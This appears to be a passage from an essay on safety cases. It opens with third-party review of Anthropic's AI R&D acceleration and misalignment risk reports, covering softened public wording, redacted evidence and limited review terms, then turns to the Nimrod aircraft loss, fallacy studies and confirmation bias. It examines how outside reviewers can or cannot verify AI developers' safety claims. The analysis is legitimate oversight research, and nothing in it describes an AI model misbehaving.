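The August report raised a problem of wording. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public report that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought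 more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but the public wording had dropped its qualifier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, and judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The phrase "observes or expects" also combines a measurement and a forecast, which need different evidence. Cotra, who works at METR, read the threshold as already crossed, although Anthropic had said in a securities filing that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

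Readers outside these companies can check very little of this. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That concern is real, but the redactions leave the public with a claim and METR's word that the evidence supports it.

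The terms of review vary too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal report and call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. For the system card of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

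Even a thorough review does not establish whether the reviewers tested the model that the public uses. The shuttle's claims apply to software release 3.2, and an inspector could check which release is installed. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders cannot make this check for a model that runs on its developer's computers, and cannot tell whether the published record of a test is complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where the norm is that others can rebuild each component and confirm that it matches.

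## Whether clearer terms and structure improve safety

People who write standards or develop notations for safety cases expect clear terms and an explicit structure to help others find mistakes before a system hurts anyone. Some kinds of evidence can test this expectation better than others. An accident inquiry can trace how a flawed safety case contributed to one disaster, but has nothing to compare it with. Researchers who read published cases can count the faults in them, but can't tell what the faults led to. Interviews show what engineers believe. An experiment could show whether reviewers find more faults in a clearer case, but very few such experiments have been done.

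### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, entered a compartment low in the fuselage and touched a hot-air pipe. The manufacturer had fitted the pipe in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger had existed for many years.

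Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the work went wrong. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many. The fire hazard from the hot pipe was both open and unclassified. The project team later rated it "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

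The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* also describes false statements in the case about the aircraft. The case stated that the compartment had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had none. It stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, but crews used it routinely throughout flights. It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours, but the aircraft had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. At the rate given in the case, that many leaks would have required about 30 million flying hours a year.

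### How far the words were to blame

| Fault | Main cause | Would clearer terms or structure have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire suppression system that didn't exist | Nobody checked the aircraft | Hardly |
| Hot pipe "only in use during engine start" | No input from the crews | Hardly |
| Leak rate far too low | Authors ignored service experience | A little, by making the evidence easier to find and question |
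| Danger from refuelling overflow missed | Poor search for hazards | Hardly |
| Work signed off with 40 per cent of hazards open | Concealment, and customers who didn't read the reports | Partly, if the definition of a finished case had ruled it out |
| Fire hazard rated "Tolerable" | Poor estimate of the risk | Partly, if the project team had had to justify the rating |

A claim can be clearly worded and set out in a well-drawn GSN diagram and still be false. One example is "The compartment has a fire suppression system", which anyone could have refuted by looking inside the compartment. Haddon-Cave traced most of the problems to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe that will treat a safety case as paperwork, whatever terms the standard uses.

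However, the definition of a safety case may have made this attitude easier to adopt. Tim Kelly of the University of York thinks that seeing a safety case as a document is perhaps the biggest trap. The Military Aviation Authority, summarising his argument, says early Ministry of Defence advice called a safety case "a comprehensive and structured set of documentation". By that definition, the Nimrod had a safety case as soon as the paperwork was complete. If the team had defined a safety case as an argument, a reviewer would still have needed to read it, but would have had better grounds to reject one with so many open hazards.

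Accounts of the Nimrod fire use the word "failure" in conflicting ways. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calls the accident "a pure technical failure". The Military Aviation Authority writes that the aircraft was lost "despite no technical failure", because the hot pipe and the valve that released the fuel both worked as designed. A safety case that covered only malfunctions, as ISO 26262's definition allows, could have left out the fire's most likely cause.

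Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind people that they were about managing risk rather than assuming safety. He also wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses "safety case", so we can't tell from its experience whether the new name would have changed how people worked.

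He also found that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is persuasive, since the pipe, the fuel and the earlier leaks could all have been found beforehand. But he knew which compartment to look in, while the team preparing the safety case had to consider the whole aircraft. Nobody holds an inquiry into an equally careless safety case for an aircraft that retires without an accident, so we can't learn from Nimrod how often bad cases lead to disaster.

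### Counting fallacies in real arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in safety cases for their 2006 paper, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately, marked the reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

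| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final list | Faults of language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closer vertical spacing of aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Air traffic management across Europe | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Of the 45 fallacies, ten were misleading or ambiguous uses of language. Defining every term perfectly would not fix most of the others. For example, the case for closer spacing claimed that there was enough evidence that the design of flight crews' training was valid, but three of its four reasons only stated that somebody had specified parts of the training. The case for European air traffic argued that the whole airspace was safe because each area was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an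 aircraft to a colleague in the next area. The shuttle example had the same problem when the teams responsible for detecting, deciding and stopping each met their target, but the shuttle still had too little distance to stop.

Fifteen of the 29 fallacies were repeats of a single inference, so the case contained about 15 different mistakes. Reviewer A stopped marking the repeats after the first few, which explains part of the difference between the two reviewers' counts. It doesn't explain their disagreement about language. Each reviewer found two ambiguous passages in the case, but they didn't choose any of the same ones. If two people looking for ambiguity can't agree on where it is, an instruction to "use clear terms" won't be easy to enforce.

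The table also doesn't show that GSN is harmful, even though the two cases in GSN had 43 fallacies in 11 pages and the one in prose had two in 22 pages. The cases covered different systems, and the two in GSN were preliminary. A diagram may also make bad reasoning easier to see, in which case the higher count would be a point in GSN's favour. The researchers would have needed the same argument in both forms to separate these explanations.

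Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for, five of them about language. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, have since classified the doubts that can undermine safety cases. A reviewer with either list knows what to look for, but may not find more faults as a result. Greenwell and colleagues planned to test this in controlled trials with students and engineers.

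### What practitioners report

Engineers who use safety cases mostly think they help. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who valued assurance cases for communication but had trouble with software tools, fitting the work into existing processes and a shortage of experienced staff. Agreeing on terms would not solve these problems. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common the problems are, though they are enough to show that they exist.

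Wei and colleagues similarly report that companies adopting GSN find that it makes the safety argument easier to understand. This is plausible, but companies that found the notation useless are less likely to have kept using it and reported on it. Wide use isn't much better evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. This shows that the notation is practical on a large scale, but a contractor may use it simply because the customer expects it.

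Regulators, who see many more safety cases than any one engineer does, have found specific confusions over terms. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, warns its inspectors about safety cases that confuse "categorisation" with "classification". Categorisation means deciding how important a safety function is, and classification means deciding how rigorously to engineer the equipment that performs it. ONR explains that if a team confuses the two, the plant may not adequately deliver the function. A shuttle developer could make the same mistake by rating "stop for pedestrians" as vital and assuming that this also settles how thoroughly to test the brake controller.

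ONR also describes assumptions that are later treated as facts. An early chapter might assume that two safety systems are far enough apart that a single fire wouldn't destroy both, and later chapters then rely on this as if somebody had shown it. The distinction between a claim and an assumption is meant to prevent this. If the case labelled the assumption each time it used it, readers would easily notice that the evidence was missing. This is the best practical argument for careful terms in this evidence, though ONR doesn't report how often the mistake occurs or what it leads to.

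The Military Aviation Authority makes the most direct connection between definitions and safety. It writes that people had used "safety case" inconsistently and with various prefixes, "potentially leading to confused, incoherent and thus ineffective Safety Management". Its audits found that the development and use of a robust safety case was poorly defined and therefore poorly understood, especially while the armed forces were buying new aircraft. One consequence, according to the manual, is that problems dealt with only after an aircraft enters service often restrict how crews can use it. But the audits show only that poor definitions and poor understanding occurred together. Both might have arisen because staff had little time to think about safety cases.

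Unclear definitions also make the debate about safety cases harder to follow. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, White (2014) suggests that much of the disagreement about whether safety cases are any good probably comes from disagreement about what a safety case is. An engineer who defends safety cases as a continuing argument and one who criticizes them as a set of reports may both be right, because they are describing different things.

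### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson's well-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) centres on this bias. She wrote that different definitions "seem to be rife" and chose a narrow one, in which a safety case is an argument for why a system is safe. Someone whose job is to write that argument will naturally look for evidence of safety. The shuttle's developer would look up the 300 perfect runs on the test track and have no particular reason to test the shuttle in the rain with someone carrying an umbrella.

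Haddon-Cave found the same tendency in military safety cases generally. People wrote them to argue that a system was safe when they should have examined why it might not be. ONR's experience also supports Leveson. ONR describes a "good news culture" in some nuclear safety cases, and reports that when authors fill a gap in the evidence with expert judgement, that judgement usually favours the claim. If the experts were unbiased, they would sometimes conclude that the plant needed more work.

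In the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave wrote that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. He blamed the way people produced them, but called the method itself "invaluable" and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep it. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* is therefore only partly fair when it states that the inquiry cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident.

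Not everyone accepts that the bias exists. White, who had written several safety cases, agrees that an author sets out to argue that a system is safe, but replies that an author can claim only what the evidence supports. Another contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew many assessors who worked with safety cases and saw no systematic bias in them. He pointed out that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities, which don't call it a safety case, and asked why the two should differ. His point about assessors is reasonable, but it applies less to authors, who decide which evidence the assessors see.

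Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases, though they reject others, such as the claim that developers only ever write them at the end of development. Supporters have proposed three main remedies for the bias.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously because of this bias. A regulator has no product to sell and can ask the questions that the safety case's author avoided. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, who approved reports without reading them. A witness at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash complained that auditors chased "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Independence helps only if the reviewer has the skill, time and authority to dispute the content. An American developer that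 reviewed its own safety case would lack the outside challenge that these offshore regulators provide.

**Searching for defeaters.** *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) holds that a good case should also cover why a system may be unsafe. This answers Leveson most directly because it changes what authors have to look for. It would also depart from older practice. Greenwell and colleagues left some fallacies about refutation off their list because refutations "seldom appear in safety cases". Even with this change, a biased author can choose easy objections and answer all of them.

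Starting a safety case early makes it easier to be honest about weaknesses. If the shuttle's developer writes the claim about detecting pedestrians before buying cameras, it can respond to the umbrella problem by buying better ones. After it has built 20 shuttles, it will be tempted to write what Kelly calls an "apologetic" safety case, which explains why a known weakness doesn't matter. Starting early wasn't possible for the Nimrod, whose designers had finished decades before anyone required a safety case. For an old system like that, Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advise against trying to reconstruct the safety case that its designers should have written. They would look for its hazards as it operates now, and argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe".

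### Size and readability

Langari and Maibaum (2013) write in *Safety Cases* that safety cases can be too big and hard to read, that fallacious reasoning in them is difficult to identify, and that regulators face further challenges in assessing them. The two reviewers who marked different passages as ambiguous had some of these difficulties with texts no longer than 22 pages.

Diagrams are meant to help, but Haddon-Cave had seen GSN drawings that were "yards long". Kelly, who helped to develop GSN, warns that complex, coloured diagrams easily dazzle people and make them overconfident. Haddon-Cave mainly recommended making safety cases shorter, easier to understand and focused on the most serious hazards. ONR asks authors to keep detail out of the main document and refer to it instead, but it also complains about cases in which a reader can't follow the trail from that document to the evidence.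 A shorter case therefore needs better references so that reviewers can check the argument as well as understand it.

Independent review and a search for defeaters both add material, so they make this problem worse. If the shuttle's case has 200 claims and a reviewer attaches three defeaters to each, the next reader has 600 objections to consider, most of them probably minor. Putting the serious ones first would help, but somebody has to judge which ones are serious.

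### Whether assurance cases "work"

Researchers have also tried to find out whether the whole method is effective. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), in a report for NASA, presented 12 examples of assurance cases from various fields and reviewed methods for evaluating them. They followed it in 2017 with *Understanding What it Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, which is cited in a presentation by the American research organisation MITRE (2025). A safety case might work by winning a regulator's approval, helping engineers find a hazard they had missed or preventing accidents. Approval does not guarantee the other two, and the Nimrod's safety case won approval but did not prevent a fatal accident.

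Habli and colleagues cite the 2017 report for the many benefits that supporters claim, but find little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve. They add that one could ask the same questions about any safety activity. That is a fair reason not to single out safety cases, but it doesn't help a town decide whether to pay for one.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a 2003 review of published work on the British regime by the consultancy Vectra. The review, which Wilkinson quotes, found "good support" for the view that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, and it can't separate the effect of a well-organised argument from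 that of a legal duty to examine hazards. Any rule that made managers spend several months doing so might have worked as well.

Evidence about accidents is weaker still. Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases had "much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data didn't support her claim. He had helped to develop the British regime as an offshore regulator, so he isn't neutral, but he is right that such a claim needs figures. He also concedes that the figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they can't show what changed when it was introduced.

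They agree that rigorous studies are scarce, and Wilkinson explains why. Major disasters are rare, other things change at the same time as the rules, and common injuries such as falls are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Suppose an industry has 300 platforms, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year. It would have a 41 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without one. If safety cases halved the risk, the chance would rise to 64 per cent. So 30 years without a disaster would be only about 1.6 times as likely if safety cases halved the risk as if they did nothing.

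Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and suggest that hospitals might best use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. They note that safety cases have been criticised for sometimes encouraging a "tick-box" approach, and that hospitals' safety management is arguably less mature than that of traditional safety-critical industries. Their suggestion seems sensible for a hospital with little practice in analysing hazards, because staff have less reason to hide a risk when reporting it won't count against them.

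### Testing the terms themselves

No published study appears to isolate the effect of terminology on safety. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) comes closer than most, with an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. But a change in structure does not necessarily improve the argument. Graydon and Holloway found the same lack of testing among methods for calculating confidence.

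Comparing GSN with ordinary prose wouldn't settle the question either. To draw a case in GSN, an author has to rewrite every goal as a proposition and separate assumptions from context. If reviewers then found more faults, the improvement might come from the diagram or from the rewriting. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to change the words and keep the layout the same.

Researchers could use the shuttle's case for such an experiment by writing two prose versions of it with the same claims and test reports. In one, "detects" would always mean that the software has recognised a person. In the other, it would sometimes mean only that the software has registered an object. Both versions would contain the same separate flaw, such as the missing claim about staying stopped until the elderly man is across. The researchers would give each engineer one version at random, allow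 an hour for review, and count how many found the flaw in each version.

Suppose 40 per cent of engineers found the flaw in the muddled version and 60 per cent found it in the clear one. The researchers would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Recruiting nearly 200 safety engineers would be expensive, but it would cost little compared with a major safety case. The researchers should also count false alarms, because a reviewer could find every flaw by objecting to everything.

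Even a clear result would leave much of what went wrong with the Nimrod untested, because every engineer in the experiment would read the safety case and none would lose a contract by objecting to it.
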